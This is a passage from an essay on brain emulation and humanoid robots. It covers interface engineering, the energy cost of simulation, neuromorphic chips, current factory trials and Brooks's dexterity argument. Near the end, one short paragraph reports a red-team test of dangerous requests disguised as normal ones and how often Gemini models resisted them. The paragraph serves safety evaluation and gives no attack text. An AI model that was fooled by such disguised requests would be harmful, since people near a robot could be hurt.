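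How much time this saves depends on how much of the work is analysis. Suppose analysis would take A years at today's pace, and physical work that cannot overlap with it would take P years. If AI makes the analysis s times as fast, the total becomes:

P + A/s

If a project needs 30 years of analysis and 10 years of physical work, making the analysis ten times faster cuts the total from 40 years to 13. If it instead needs 10 years of analysis and 30 years of physical work, the same speed-up cuts the total only to 31 years, and instant analysis would save just one more year.

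| Stage | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Tracing neurons, proofreading, running microscopes | Preserving, staining, expanding and imaging tissue |
| Recording | Choosing experiments, cleaning up signals | Surgery, and watching animals behave and learn |
| Finding the rules | Fitting models, proposing what to test next | Growing cells or raising animals for each new test |
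| Testing the emulation | Running the model, comparing it with data | Checking learning and memory over days or months |

The evidence of a speed-up is clearest for mapping. Schons reports that processing the images of a mouse brain on 1,000 GPUs would have taken 226 years in 2022, but takes one or two years with newer software and chips. AI tracing tools also reduce the need for proofreading, and it would not be surprising if AI removed nearly all human labour from this stage well before 2040.

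Preparing the tissue is harder to speed up. A block of brain takes days to prepare for expansion microscopy, mostly because gels have to set and stains have to soak in. Schons calculates that a human brain expanded 24 times in each direction would fill about 18 cubic metres and weigh about 19 tonnes. A project could process many blocks at once, but only by buying more equipment. Better automation could still save a lot of time, since Schons says electron microscopy projects use less than 5% of their microscopes' theoretical capacity.

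Experiments on living animals are harder to speed up. Measuring how a mouse's synapses change over a month of learning takes a month. Using 100 mice gives more data but does not shorten the month, and any follow-up experiment adds another wait. AI can help most by choosing experiments well, so that fewer rounds are necessary. Researchers will also want to test the whole process on mice before mapping a human brain for emulation, because mapping destroys the brain, and a team that forgot to label an important molecule could not go back and label it.

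Schons expects AI to bring "extraordinary acceleration in some places" but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. He also points to the cost of equipment, the ethics of working with human tissue, and practical skills that take years to learn. I think he is right about the tissue and animal work, but his argument is weaker for skills and equipment because capable AI and robots could eventually supply much of both.

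Sarma and colleagues call the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in AI. It is a less reliable guide to brain emulation, because AI researchers can run most of their experiments on computers. Evidence that AI is speeding up the slower stages of emulation research would be more informative. Examples would be a map of a whole mouse brain completed without human proofreaders, or a model that uses the structure of a mammal's neurons to correctly predict how they behave.

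Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is much more optimistic than Schons about AI and biology. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argued that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology, including neuroscience, into five to ten years. But he thought uploading a human mind, though almost certainly possible in principle, would probably take longer than that even with powerful AI. Emulating a generic brain is easier than uploading a particular person, so it could happen sooner. If AI sped up the work tenfold and uploading still took more than ten years, it would have taken more than a century at the ordinary pace.

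## Connecting a brain model to a robot

Suppose one of the optimistic dates proves right and a working model of a human brain exists. The model takes in spikes and puts out spikes, while a robot's cameras, pressure sensors and motors deal in ordinary numbers. To run the robot, engineers would have to repeat this loop many times a second:

1. Read the robot's sensors.
2. Convert the readings into the spikes that a person's nerves would carry.
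3. Advance the brain model by one step.
4. Collect the spikes that leave the brain.
5. Convert them into a torque, or turning force, for each joint.

Eon's virtual fly runs a crude version of this loop, with only a few kinds of sensation and a handful of command neurons. A human brain relies on far more signals to and from its body.

### Turning sensor readings into spikes

The simplest method converts each sensor reading into a firing rate. Suppose a fingertip sensor reads a pressure that would make a touch neuron fire 50 times a second. If the brain model advances in one-millisecond steps, the software gives that neuron a 50 × 0.001 = 5% chance of firing at each step.

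Spikes drawn at random like this have the right rate but the wrong timing. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026), a survey of what robot makers could borrow from the nervous system, describes four classes of touch receptor that encode touch in the timing of their spikes. An accurate interface would need a model of each class and sensors good enough to drive those models. No existing type of artificial touch sensor matches human skin in resolution, speed and force at once.

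The brain model would also need a simulated retina between it and the camera, because a real retina compresses an image before sending it to the brain.

Cochlear implants give some reason for optimism. They reduce sound to the activity of a small number of electrodes in the inner ear, yet many deaf people learn to follow speech with them. A crude translation may be good enough if the brain can adapt to it.

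### Turning spikes into torques

Brain-machine interfaces, which let paralysed people move a cursor or a robotic arm, already decode movement from spikes. Many rely on the fact that a neuron in the motor cortex tends to fire fastest for movements in one preferred direction. If θ is the angle between that direction and the intended movement, a common rule for the firing rate λ is:

λ = λ_min + (λ_max − λ_min) × (1 + cos θ)/2

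*An energy-efficient spiking neural network with continuous learning for self-adaptive brain-machine interface* (2025) uses cosine tuning to simulate a patient's neurons, with minimum rates of 0 to 5 spikes a second and maximum rates of 40 to 100. A neuron with a range of 5 to 65 would fire 65 times a second for a movement in its preferred direction, 35 times for one at right angles to it and 5 times for one in the opposite direction. It would fire at the same rate for movements 30 degrees to the left and right of its preferred direction, so the decoder combines signals from many neurons to tell them apart.

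This gives the direction to move a hand, and ordinary robot software can work out the joint angles. But it leaves out much of what the brain controls. Zhang and Deng explain that most robot controllers specify a position for the limb to reach, whereas the nervous system's final command specifies how hard each muscle should pull.

Muscles also work in opposing pairs. If two muscles pull on a joint with forces F₁ and F₂, each at a distance r from its centre, the torque is:

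τ = r(F₁ − F₂)

If two opposing muscles each pull 4 centimetres from a joint's axis, forces of 300 and 100 newtons give a net torque of 8 newton-metres. Forces of 400 and 200 newtons give the same torque, but the joint is stiffer because both muscles are pulling harder. Someone threading a needle can hold an arm in the same position as someone bracing for a shove, but with very different stiffness. The interface therefore has to send the robot both torque and stiffness, and the robot needs motors that can follow a torque command. Some research arms can do this, but friction in the gearboxes of conventional industrial arms makes it difficult.

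### Supplying the rest of the nervous system

Spikes that leave the brain mostly act on muscles indirectly, through neurons in the spinal cord. Zhang and Deng estimate that around a million axons run from the cortex to the spinal cord and drive around 100,000 motor neurons. Most of those axons end on other neurons in the cord, which combine the brain's commands with reflexes and with signals from the brainstem. The cord also generates the rhythm of walking. When something stretches a muscle unexpectedly, a spinal reflex starts to restore the limb's position within about 30 milliseconds, and the cortex contributes 20 to 30 milliseconds later.

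A brain emulation that stopped at the base of the skull would not include the spinal cord. Engineers could map and emulate the cord too, which would add work but keep the brain matched to its own cord. They could instead write software to replace the cord, as Eon did for its fly, but that software would have to interpret commands that a particular person's brain had learned to send to that person's spinal cord.

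The brain also responds to signals from inside the body, such as hormones, blood chemistry, a full stomach and the stretch of the lungs. An emulated brainstem would keep sending commands to breathe even though the robot has no lungs, and it might react badly if it sensed no breathing. Zanichelli and colleagues note that people who lose sensory input or movement can develop problems in brain function. The robot's software would probably have to simulate internal organs that the robot does not need.

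Existing work is at a much earlier stage. *Deploying and Optimizing Embodied Simulations of Large-Scale Spiking Neural Networks* describes a model of several brain regions connected to a simulated rodent with a realistic skeleton. The rodent is fixed in place and can move only three segments of its left forelimb, which it uses to push a joystick.

### Relearning a different body

Even with a perfect interface, the brain model would have to control an unfamiliar body. A person's movements depend on their limb length, weight distribution and muscle properties, and the brain and spinal cord adapt to these over many years. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a long-running disagreement about how much this matters. One side argues that a faithful emulation may need a close copy of its original body. The other points out that people who lose limbs or receive cochlear or retinal implants keep their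 memories and personality, and concludes that an adequate body will do if the brain can adapt.

People adapt quickly to small changes in the effects of their movements. In one standard experiment, a monkey or a person moves a cursor programmed to veer to one side, and learns to compensate within a session. *Small, correlated changes in synaptic connectivity may facilitate rapid motor learning* reproduces this kind of learning in an artificial network modelled on two areas of a monkey's motor cortex. Its results suggest that small, coordinated changes in synapses may be enough to produce it. Moving to a robot body with different joints, no sense of muscle tension and twice the weight would be a much bigger change, and relearning to walk could take months, as it can after a serious injury.

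Relearning also requires plasticity, which a minimal brain emulation can omit. The models behind Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates of computing power leave out long-term plasticity, so they could not form new memories. A human brain model of that kind might run on the predicted hardware but never learn to use its new legs. In *Brain vs. Machine*, the biologist Dennis Bray argued more broadly that a copied network would be "just another electric doll" without something equivalent to development and learning.

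If the model could learn, its training could be copied, unlike a person's. A company could teach one emulation to use a particular design of robot, then install the trained version in every robot of that design.

### Running in real time

At its slowest, Lu and colleagues' simulation of 86 billion neurons ran at about 1/120 of real speed. A balance reaction that takes a person 0.1 seconds would take that model 12 seconds, but a person-sized robot that starts to topple hits the floor within a second or two. After one second of falling, the model would have simulated about 8 milliseconds of brain activity, less than a stretch reflex takes.

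A brain model that runs slower than real time can still control a virtual body, because the software can slow the simulated world to match. It could also control a physical robot that cannot fall over, such as an arm bolted to a table, but reaching for a cup would take about four minutes instead of two seconds. The robot could not catch a ball or hold a conversation.

Faster processors alone may not fix this. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak computing speed has tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips only 1.4-fold. At those rates, a 120-fold improvement takes about nine years if computing speed is the bottleneck and 28 years if the links are. The 28-year figure is more relevant to brain simulations because they spend much of their time passing spikes between chips.

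Simulations of small networks have improved much faster. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 simulations of the same patch of cortex. The patch lies beneath one square millimetre of the brain's surface and has about 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. In 2014 a computer needed several minutes to simulate one second of its activity. By 2023 a cluster of 35 specialised chips could do it in a twentieth of a second. That is fast enough for any robot, but a human brain has nearly a million times as many neurons, and their spikes would have to travel across a far larger machine.

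### Power and batteries

A human brain uses about 20 watts. Senk and colleagues measured how much energy simulations use each time a spike reaches a synapse. The figure fell from 9.9 microjoules in the least efficient 2018 study to 0.048 in the best 2023 one. Multiplying by the number of synapses and the average firing rate gives the power a whole brain would need in real time:

P = energy per event × synapses × spikes per second

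The table uses the best figure, 0.048 microjoules. The last column is calculated for a two-kilowatt-hour battery, roughly what a full-sized humanoid carries, and excludes the power the motors need.

| | Synapses | Spikes per neuron per second | Power | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | | | 20 watts | 100 hours |
| Simulation | 100 trillion | 1 | 4.8 megawatts | 1.5 seconds |
| Simulation | 100 trillion | 7 | 34 megawatts | 0.2 seconds |
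| Simulation | 860 trillion | 1 | 41 megawatts | 0.17 seconds |
| Simulation | 860 trillion | 7 | 289 megawatts | 0.02 seconds |

These numbers are probably too low, because sending spikes across a large machine takes more energy than sending them within a small one. The Fudan simulation provides a rough check. If each of its 14,012 GPUs drew 300 watts, a plausible figure for such chips, together they would draw 4.2 megawatts. The simulation takes 65 seconds to compute one second of brain activity, so it would use 273 million joules for that second, compared with 20 for a real brain. That is about 0.8 microjoules for each spike that reaches a synapse, which is within the range that Senk and colleagues found.

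The brain model could stay in a data centre and control the robot by radio. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, 41 megawatts costs about $4,100 an hour, so the robot would be an expensive replacement for a person. The radio link would also add a delay. Engineers could build the fast reflexes into the robot, much as the spinal cord handles them in the body, but the brain model would still have to adapt to sensory signals arriving slightly late.

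Energy use per event fell about 200-fold in those five years. If it kept falling at that pace, a simulation that now needs 41 megawatts would match the brain's 20 watts in about 14 years. That pace is unlikely to continue, because part of the gain came from tuning hardware and software to this particular network. But a robot maker would only need to reach a few hundred watts, and Kaku's deadline leaves more than 70 years to do it.

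### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips save energy in one of the ways the brain does. Many of them do most of their work only when a spike arrives, instead of updating every neuron and synapse at each step. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this event-driven approach could cut the computation needed to simulate a whole brain by a few orders of magnitude, though it saves less when many neurons fire often.

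IBM's TrueNorth chip had a million neurons and 256 million synapses in 2014. Intel's Hala Point, a system at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Seventy-five Hala Points would have enough neurons for a human brain, but it would take about 6,700 to provide 860 trillion synapses.

Brain-like hardware has not always outperformed ordinary chips. SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine from the University of Manchester, first ran Senk and colleagues' model of a patch of cortex in real time in 2019, using about 0.6 microjoules per event. In 2023, a single gaming graphics card ran it almost four times faster than real time, using 0.074 microjoules per event. The comparison favours the graphics card because its transistors are several generations newer. The best result came from chips that engineers had configured for this kind of network,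 so specialised designs still seem to have an advantage.

### Walking rhythms and the cerebellum

Robot makers can also take a single idea from neuroscience without modeling the rest of the brain. The designers of neuromorphic chips needed to know how spikes work but did not need a map of any brain. Physiologists did not need one either to infer the existence of central pattern generators, the circuits that produce the rhythm of walking. Their evidence came from animals that could still make stepping movements after surgeons had cut the spinal cord off from the brain.

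Engineers can represent each leg of a robot by an oscillator, whose phase θ shows how far the leg is through its stride. The oscillators adjust to one another. For legs i and j:

dθᵢ/dt = 2πf + w sin(θⱼ − θᵢ − φ)

Here f is the stepping frequency, w is the strength of the connection and φ is the desired gap between the legs, such as half a stride for a person walking. If leg i falls behind, the sine term becomes positive and speeds the leg up until the gap returns to φ.

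*CPG-RL* (2022) combines such oscillators with reinforcement learning. A network trained in simulation sets the frequency and amplitude of each oscillator, and the oscillators generate the steps. The brain and spinal cord divide the work in a similar way. When the network controlled a real four-legged robot, the robot kept walking while carrying 13.75 kilograms, more than its own weight.

Engineers have drawn ideas from the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, for even longer. The American engineer James Albus published a theory of how it works in 1971 and a controller for robot arms based on that theory in 1975, 11 years before biologists finished the worm's wiring diagram. His controller stores each correction across several memory cells, and nearby positions share some of those cells. If a position activates ten cells and the arm's command there is 5 units too weak, the controller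 adds 0.5 to each cell. A nearby position that shares eight of the ten then gets a correction of 4 units without any practice. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) still cites both of Albus's papers.

*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) adds a small learning circuit to a trained robot controller. When a fault makes the robot move in unexpected ways, the circuit corrects the controller's commands without changing the controller. All the tests were in simulation, using an arm and three walking and running bodies, including a humanoid.

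The biology behind this design is open to question. The circuit detects errors and corrects them quickly, but *Cerebellar Contributions to Action and Cognition* (2025), a review of decades of research, concludes that the cerebellum supports prediction and is relatively unimportant for reacting to errors. The robot controller could still work well even if the biology is wrong, but decoding a brain requires an accurate account of how it works.

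### Finding the way home like a bee

Honeybees make short learning flights around the hive before they go foraging, then fly home from several kilometres away in a nearly straight line. They keep a running estimate of their position from the directions and distances they have flown, and correct it near the hive using remembered views.

In *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (2026), Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues gave a small drone the same strategy. On its learning flight, the drone collects images in every direction and labels each with its estimate of the way home. A tiny neural network learns to predict the way home from the image. On later flights, the drone returns using its running estimate, then switches to the network for the last stretch. In simulation, the drone had to learn only about 4% of the area it could fly over.

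The real drone came back to within half a metre of home on every flight of 30 to 110 metres, using a 3.4-kilobyte network. With a 42-kilobyte network, it returned home on 70% of flights of 200 to 600 metres in windy conditions. The most memory-efficient map-based system that Ou and colleagues cite uses 500 kilobytes to cover an area of 4 by 5 metres. For the longest flights, the researchers put objects on the open ground as landmarks, and in most experiments a laptop trained the network.

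Ou and colleagues drew mainly on the behaviour of bees. Biologists understand how insects keep track of their position down to individual neurons, but are less sure how they remember views. *Investigating visual navigation using spiking neural network models* (Jesusanmi, Azevedo Amin and colleagues, 2024) examines the mushroom bodies, a pair of brain structures where ants probably store these memories. Evidence that the mushroom bodies recognise familiar views comes from behaviour, computer models and studies of brain damage. A connectome could help to settle how they do it, but the drone's designers did not need one.

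### The virtual rodent

Building a controller for a body can also help scientists understand the brain. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) trained an artificial neural network to move a simulated rat, then compared the network's activity with neural activity in real rats.

Researchers filmed rats moving freely in an arena with six cameras while electrodes recorded neurons in the motor cortex or in part of the striatum, a deeper region involved in movement. Software turned the films into the movements of a simulated skeleton with 38 joints that an artificial neural network could control. Fifty times a second, the network received the simulated body's current state and the real rat's next movements, up to a fifth of a second ahead, and had to produce the torques that would make the body follow them. It learned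 through trial and reward from 847 five-second clips, about 70 minutes in all, and could then imitate movements from the rest of the 607 hours of recordings.

Nobody trained the network to match the rats' brain activity, but Aldarondo and colleagues found that its artificial neurons predicted the activity of the real ones better than any measurement of the rats' movements did, including joint angles, speeds and forces. Networks that imitated rats better also tended to resemble their brains more closely. A software bug had excluded many neurons from the analysis, but Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, reported the same conclusions with the full set of 2,654 neurons from the striatum and 1,177 from the motor cortex.

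The result suggests that these regions help work out which forces will produce a desired movement. Networks that learned a different job, such as predicting the body's next state from its current state and action, did not match the neurons as well. In Marr's terms, the study gives evidence about the problem these regions solve but little about how their circuits solve it. It used no wiring map, and its simulated rat has motors at the joints instead of muscles.

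Aldarondo and colleagues also trained networks to control bodies with between half and twice the normal mass, or with a heavier or lighter head. These networks often imitated the rats less well, and many predicted the rats' neural activity less accurately, even though each had learned with its altered body from the start. An emulated human brain might have more trouble controlling a robot, because it would have spent decades learning to control a human body.

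## Humanlike robots built without a decoded brain

Engineers trained the humanoid robots that carmakers were testing in 2026 on images, text and recorded movements. The robots do not run on a model of a brain. Their success can't prove Kaku wrong, because decoding a brain might still help. But the more skills robots gain without brain decoding, the less it can contribute to his "giant step."

### Moravec's argument from computing power

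Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 1999) that a humanlike robot needs roughly as much computing power as a brain, but not a copy of one. The magazine printed an updated version in 2008.

He started from the retina, whose circuits detect edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, ten times a second. In his experience of robot vision, each detection takes a computer at least 100 instructions:

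1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second

The circuitry weighs about 0.02 grams and the brain 1,500 grams, or 75,000 times as much. Scaling up by weight gives 75 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain, which Moravec rounded to 100 trillion.

The estimate is crude, because the rest of the brain may do much more or much less computing per gram than the retina. But if computing power doubles every two years, even an estimate that is 100 times too low would delay his dates by only about 13 years.

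Moravec's estimate of the computing power of a human brain is about what Zanichelli and colleagues estimate is needed to simulate a mouse brain. Their lower estimate for simulating a human brain, which uses point neurons, is 260 times Moravec's. They counted the computation needed to update every neuron and synapse, while Moravec counted what efficient software would need to do the same job using its own methods. By his measure, a single large GPU already has the computing power of a human brain.

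Moravec expected robots to pass through four stages. The dates here come from the 2008 version.

| Stage | Instructions a second | What the robot can do | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 20 billion | Almost any simple chore, if someone programs it | 2010 | Missed |
| Mouse | 100 billion | Improve with practice, through rewards | None given | |
| Monkey | 5 trillion | Learn by rehearsing in simulation | None given | |
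| Human | 100 trillion | Reason abstractly and generalise | 2040 | Not yet due |

The missed date is informative because computers reached the required speed on time. By 2008 a few high-end desktops could execute 50 billion instructions a second, more than twice what the lizard stage required, but nobody had a robot that could do most household chores. The stages have also come out of order. Robots now learn in simulation, as Moravec expected of the monkey stage, but struggle with chores he assigned to the lizard stage.

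Moravec said it would count against his view if robots had enough computing power to match a whole brain but still lacked some human or animal skill, because brains would then have some ability that computers lack. It is too early to draw that conclusion, since chips this powerful are recent and software takes time to catch up. His date of 2040 is still possible, particularly given how quickly AI has advanced at intellectual tasks, though the physical half of his prediction looks harder to achieve.

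### How a current humanoid works

Current humanoids usually combine a slower system that decides what to do with a faster one that controls the motors. Google DeepMind (2025) divides the slower part between two models. One plans the task and describes each step in ordinary language. The other is a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements. A typical loop runs like this:

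1. The planning model looks at the camera images and chooses the next step, such as picking up a particular bracket.
2. The action model proposes movements for the arms and hands.
3. The fast controller converts these into motor commands and keeps the robot upright.
4. The planning model checks whether the step worked, then repeats it or moves on.

The planning model does not have to be very fast. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that its July 2026 planner finds the right moment in a task, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is good enough for deciding when to start the next job, but a robot losing its balance must respond much faster.

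Action models learn mainly from demonstrations. An operator steers the robot through a task lasting 10 to 30 seconds, often with a virtual reality headset, and repeats it hundreds of times. Suppose the camera image is o, the instruction is l and the operator's movement is a. In the simplest form of training, software adjusts the model π to reduce the average value of:

(π(o, l) − a)²

The model learns to do what the operator did in situations that looked similar. This works well for jobs like folding a towel, which can crumple into far more shapes than a programmer could list. But a small mistake can put the robot in a position that no operator demonstrated, and its next movement may then be worse.

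Engineers train the fast controller in simulation, where a robot can fall thousands of times without breaking. *Simulation and Human Mocap* describes HOVER, a controller from the chip company NVIDIA and its collaborators that transferred to real robots without further training. It accepts instructions such as target positions for the head and hands, joint angles, or a speed for the whole body. A person or an action model can supply these instructions.

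Many walking robots also rely on a rule from about 1969. If x is the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass, h is its height, a is its horizontal acceleration and g is gravity, the "zero-moment point" on level ground is approximately:

p = x − ha/g

The robot stays balanced as long as p stays beneath its feet. For example, if the centre of mass is 0.9 metres up and accelerates forwards at 1 metre per second squared, p is about 9 centimetres behind it. If the centre of mass is above the ankle and the heel extends only 6 centimetres behind the ankle, the robot starts to tip backwards. It has to accelerate more gently or take a step.

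General-purpose language models can replace the planner, but they are poor substitutes for the fast controller. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that these models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly. They can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. *Robot-Use Agents* adds that the models are slow between commands and may be less reliable than established robot software.

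### Results from factories and tests

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest action model on 10 November 2026. The company had tried it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each in the right container. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

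Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the task lasted or how fast the line moved. The number of attempts affects how precise the reported success rate is. If the robot succeeded 24 times out of 25, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to almost 100%. If it succeeded 960 times out of 1,000, the range would be about 95% to 97%.

Even a true 96% success rate would be low for a factory. A robot that handled one part a minute for eight hours would make 480 attempts and fail about 19 times. Moravec found that customers wanted mobile robots to work for at least six months without needing attention. If six months is 125 shifts, that standard would allow one failure in 60,000 attempts. The comparison is a little harsh, since a robot that drops a bracket may be able to pick it up again, whereas Moravec's customers complained about robots that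 got lost or fell down stairs.

The trial also covered one narrow job, for which the robot had special training. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, says in 宋子乔's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026) performance improved markedly after a few weeks of this training and fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line.

Results across a wider range of tasks are much more mixed. Google DeepMind released an earlier model in July, which Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) describes as controlling a robot from its feet to its fingertips. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collects the company's own figures:

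| Task | Robot and hand | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up from a shelf | Apollo, Inspire hands | 76.3% |
| Pick up from a table | Apollo, Inspire hands | 68.4% |
| Pick up from the floor | Apollo, Inspire hands | 45.7% |
| Unscrew a light bulb | Apollo, SharpaWave hands | 92% |
| Tie a rubbish bag | Apollo, SharpaWave hands | 44% |
| Handle a ziplock bag | Apollo, SharpaWave hands | 40% |
| Screw in a light bulb | Apollo, SharpaWave hands | 36% |
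| Use a dustpan | Apollo, SharpaWave hands | 32% |
| General picking and placing | Franka Duo, gripper | 74.2% |

The two light bulb tasks differ sharply. To screw in a bulb, the robot has to line up the thread, which people do largely by feel. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* concluded that the robots were still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest jobs.

凤凰网科技 reports that in laboratory tests on more than 200 tasks, the November model succeeded 30 to 100% more often than an earlier baseline, depending on the task, and worked 20 to 30% faster. Doubling a 36% success rate would still leave the robot failing more than a quarter of the time.

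Carmakers are still mostly running trials. In June, eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) reported that BMW was expanding its tests in Spartanburg, US, and Leipzig, Germany. In August, Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reported that people were still faster than the carmakers' humanoids. Hexagon Robotics has larger ambitions. In *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* (Koetsier, 2026), its president, Arnaud Robert, discussed how to put 1,000 of its Aeon humanoids to work.

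These robots have a humanlike form, but none has shown anything close to the general competence that Kaku's prediction requires.

### Brooks's case on dexterity

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks current methods will not give humanoid robots humanlike dexterity. He makes this case in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay dated 26 September 2025 (Edwards, 2025, *Rodney Brooks says humanoid robots matching human skills is ‘pure fantasy’*). The essay begins with companies' promise that humanoids will take over existing manual jobs without any changes to the workplace, which would require robots with something like human skill with their hands.

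Figure and Tesla, two leading companies, planned to teach their robots this skill largely with videos of people at work. They hoped to repeat the success of speech recognition, image labelling and language models, in which networks learned from huge amounts of data with little human guidance.

Brooks argues that this story leaves out some of the help people gave those networks. Speech software first cuts sound into short frames and separates the frequencies, using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image networks are designed to detect a pattern wherever it appears in a picture. Kunihiko Fukushima borrowed this design from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models receive text already divided into words and parts of words.

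Engineers have no comparable preparation for touch. They have never had to record a touch, send it elsewhere and play it back to another person, so they do not know which parts of the signal matter. A video of a hand captures almost none of that signal.

People rely heavily on that signal. Brooks cites a 1979 estimate of about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors in the hairless skin of the hand, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a demonstration he describes from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel forces in the rest of her hand.

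Brooks also questions what the robots learn. Many systems learn a policy, a rule that maps current sensor readings to an immediate action. He suspects that people instead follow a plan made up of smaller tasks and use touch to adjust it as they go. If so, robots will also need a way to learn such plans.

Brooks does not expect profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity until after September 2035. He thinks robots that can simply replace people in manual jobs are at least decades away. He has a commercial interest in this forecast because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why anyone would want those when humanoids are coming.

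### The replies to Brooks

The best reply to Brooks comes from Benjie Holson, his colleague at Robust.AI, who had proposed a "humanoid Olympics" of 15 everyday tasks, including hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Holson chose tasks he thought robots couldn't do without good hands or a sense of touch. Within months robots were succeeding at his challenges, and he says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do.

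Holson had assumed that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensing, but the company Physical Intelligence told him that it used only vision and enough demonstrations. This is a serious problem for Brooks's argument, because when a reader suggested that a slow robot could still be useful, Brooks replied that current approaches would not be able to learn the tasks at all.

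The match demonstration is also weaker evidence than it looks. The woman still lit the match, even though she had suddenly lost the feeling in her fingertips after a lifetime of handling objects with it. A robot that has never had touch can learn to depend on other cues from the start.

Another reader pointed to a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity was very different from other people's and would not be enough for many factory or nursing jobs. He gave the example of reaching into a bag and picking out the right object by feel. Cameras on a robot's head will not help with that, however many demonstrations the robot learns from.

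Brooks's general claim that video cannot teach dexterity now looks too strong, but his doubts about replacing human workers look better supported. A robot can learn to insert a key from hundreds of demonstrations and still be unable to handle an unfamiliar lock, a dark cupboard or a wet glove. In 2026 no humanoid could do most of what a factory worker's hands can do.

### What would fix the remaining weaknesses

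More data will probably help most with dexterity on familiar tasks. Apptronik has a 90,000-square-foot site in Austin, Texas, where robots collect training data for its work with Google DeepMind. Abdullahi (2026), in *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’*, reported the site's opening in July.

Robot hands will probably need better hardware as well. Moravec thought in 2008 that robot bodies were already adequate for manual work and that only their computers were lacking. Brooks disagrees, saying that nobody has made jointed fingers strong, tough and durable enough for industry. Most robot hands still have two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s.

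A robot needs touch sensors before it can learn from touch. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has built a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own. The wearer moves the robot's fingers and feels some of the forces on their joints, while sensors on the robot hand record what it touches. With enough recordings, a model could learn which touch signals matter.

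Researchers have identified 15 families of neurons involved in touch, including some that detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Sensor designers could use this knowledge without waiting for anyone to decode a whole brain, because it comes from studying nerves in the skin and their connections.

Robots become reliable mostly through experience. Moravec noted that some industrial robots had run for years without a fault because engineers repeatedly corrected the most frequent remaining failure. They had managed this only on fixed routes, where less could go wrong. A large fleet would reveal rare problems faster. If 1,000 robots each made 480 attempts in a shift, a failure that happened once in 100,000 attempts would occur about five times a shift.

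A reliable robot must also resist misuse, because anyone who can talk to it can try to trick it. Google DeepMind has published a test with hundreds of dangerous requests disguised as normal ones. 凤凰网科技 reports that the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of these attacks, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. Neither figure applies to the action model used at Mercedes-Benz. Better training seems to be making models harder to trick without help from brain research.

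Humanoid robots waste energy when they walk mainly because of how they are built. People store energy in their tendons at each step and reuse it in the next. Some mechanical walkers can go down a gentle slope with no motors. Most humanoids have stiff legs and use powerful motors to stay balanced, which takes energy. Springier legs should help, and designing them requires knowledge of muscles and tendons more than of brains.

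Powerful motors also make a fall dangerous. Brooks points out that doubling a robot's size in every direction makes it eight times as heavy, so its limbs carry about eight times as much energy at the same speed. A fall releases about 16 times as much energy, because the heavier body also falls twice as far. He advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-sized walking robot. Factories can keep people out of the robot's area, but a robot that helps an elderly person out of bed has to be safe close to a person.

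Robot hardware will not improve as quickly as computer chips have. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as saying that machines doing physical work might, at best, eventually become about four times cheaper, because they still have to lift and move the same loads.

Knowledge of the brain could help robots most with learning from few examples. A person can often copy a simple task after seeing it once, while an action model may need hundreds of demonstrations. Larger models may narrow the gap, since a model that has learned many tasks has less to learn for the next one. The Next Web reports that Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to a new type of robot in a few hours, although moving existing skills to a new body is easier than learning an unfamiliar job.

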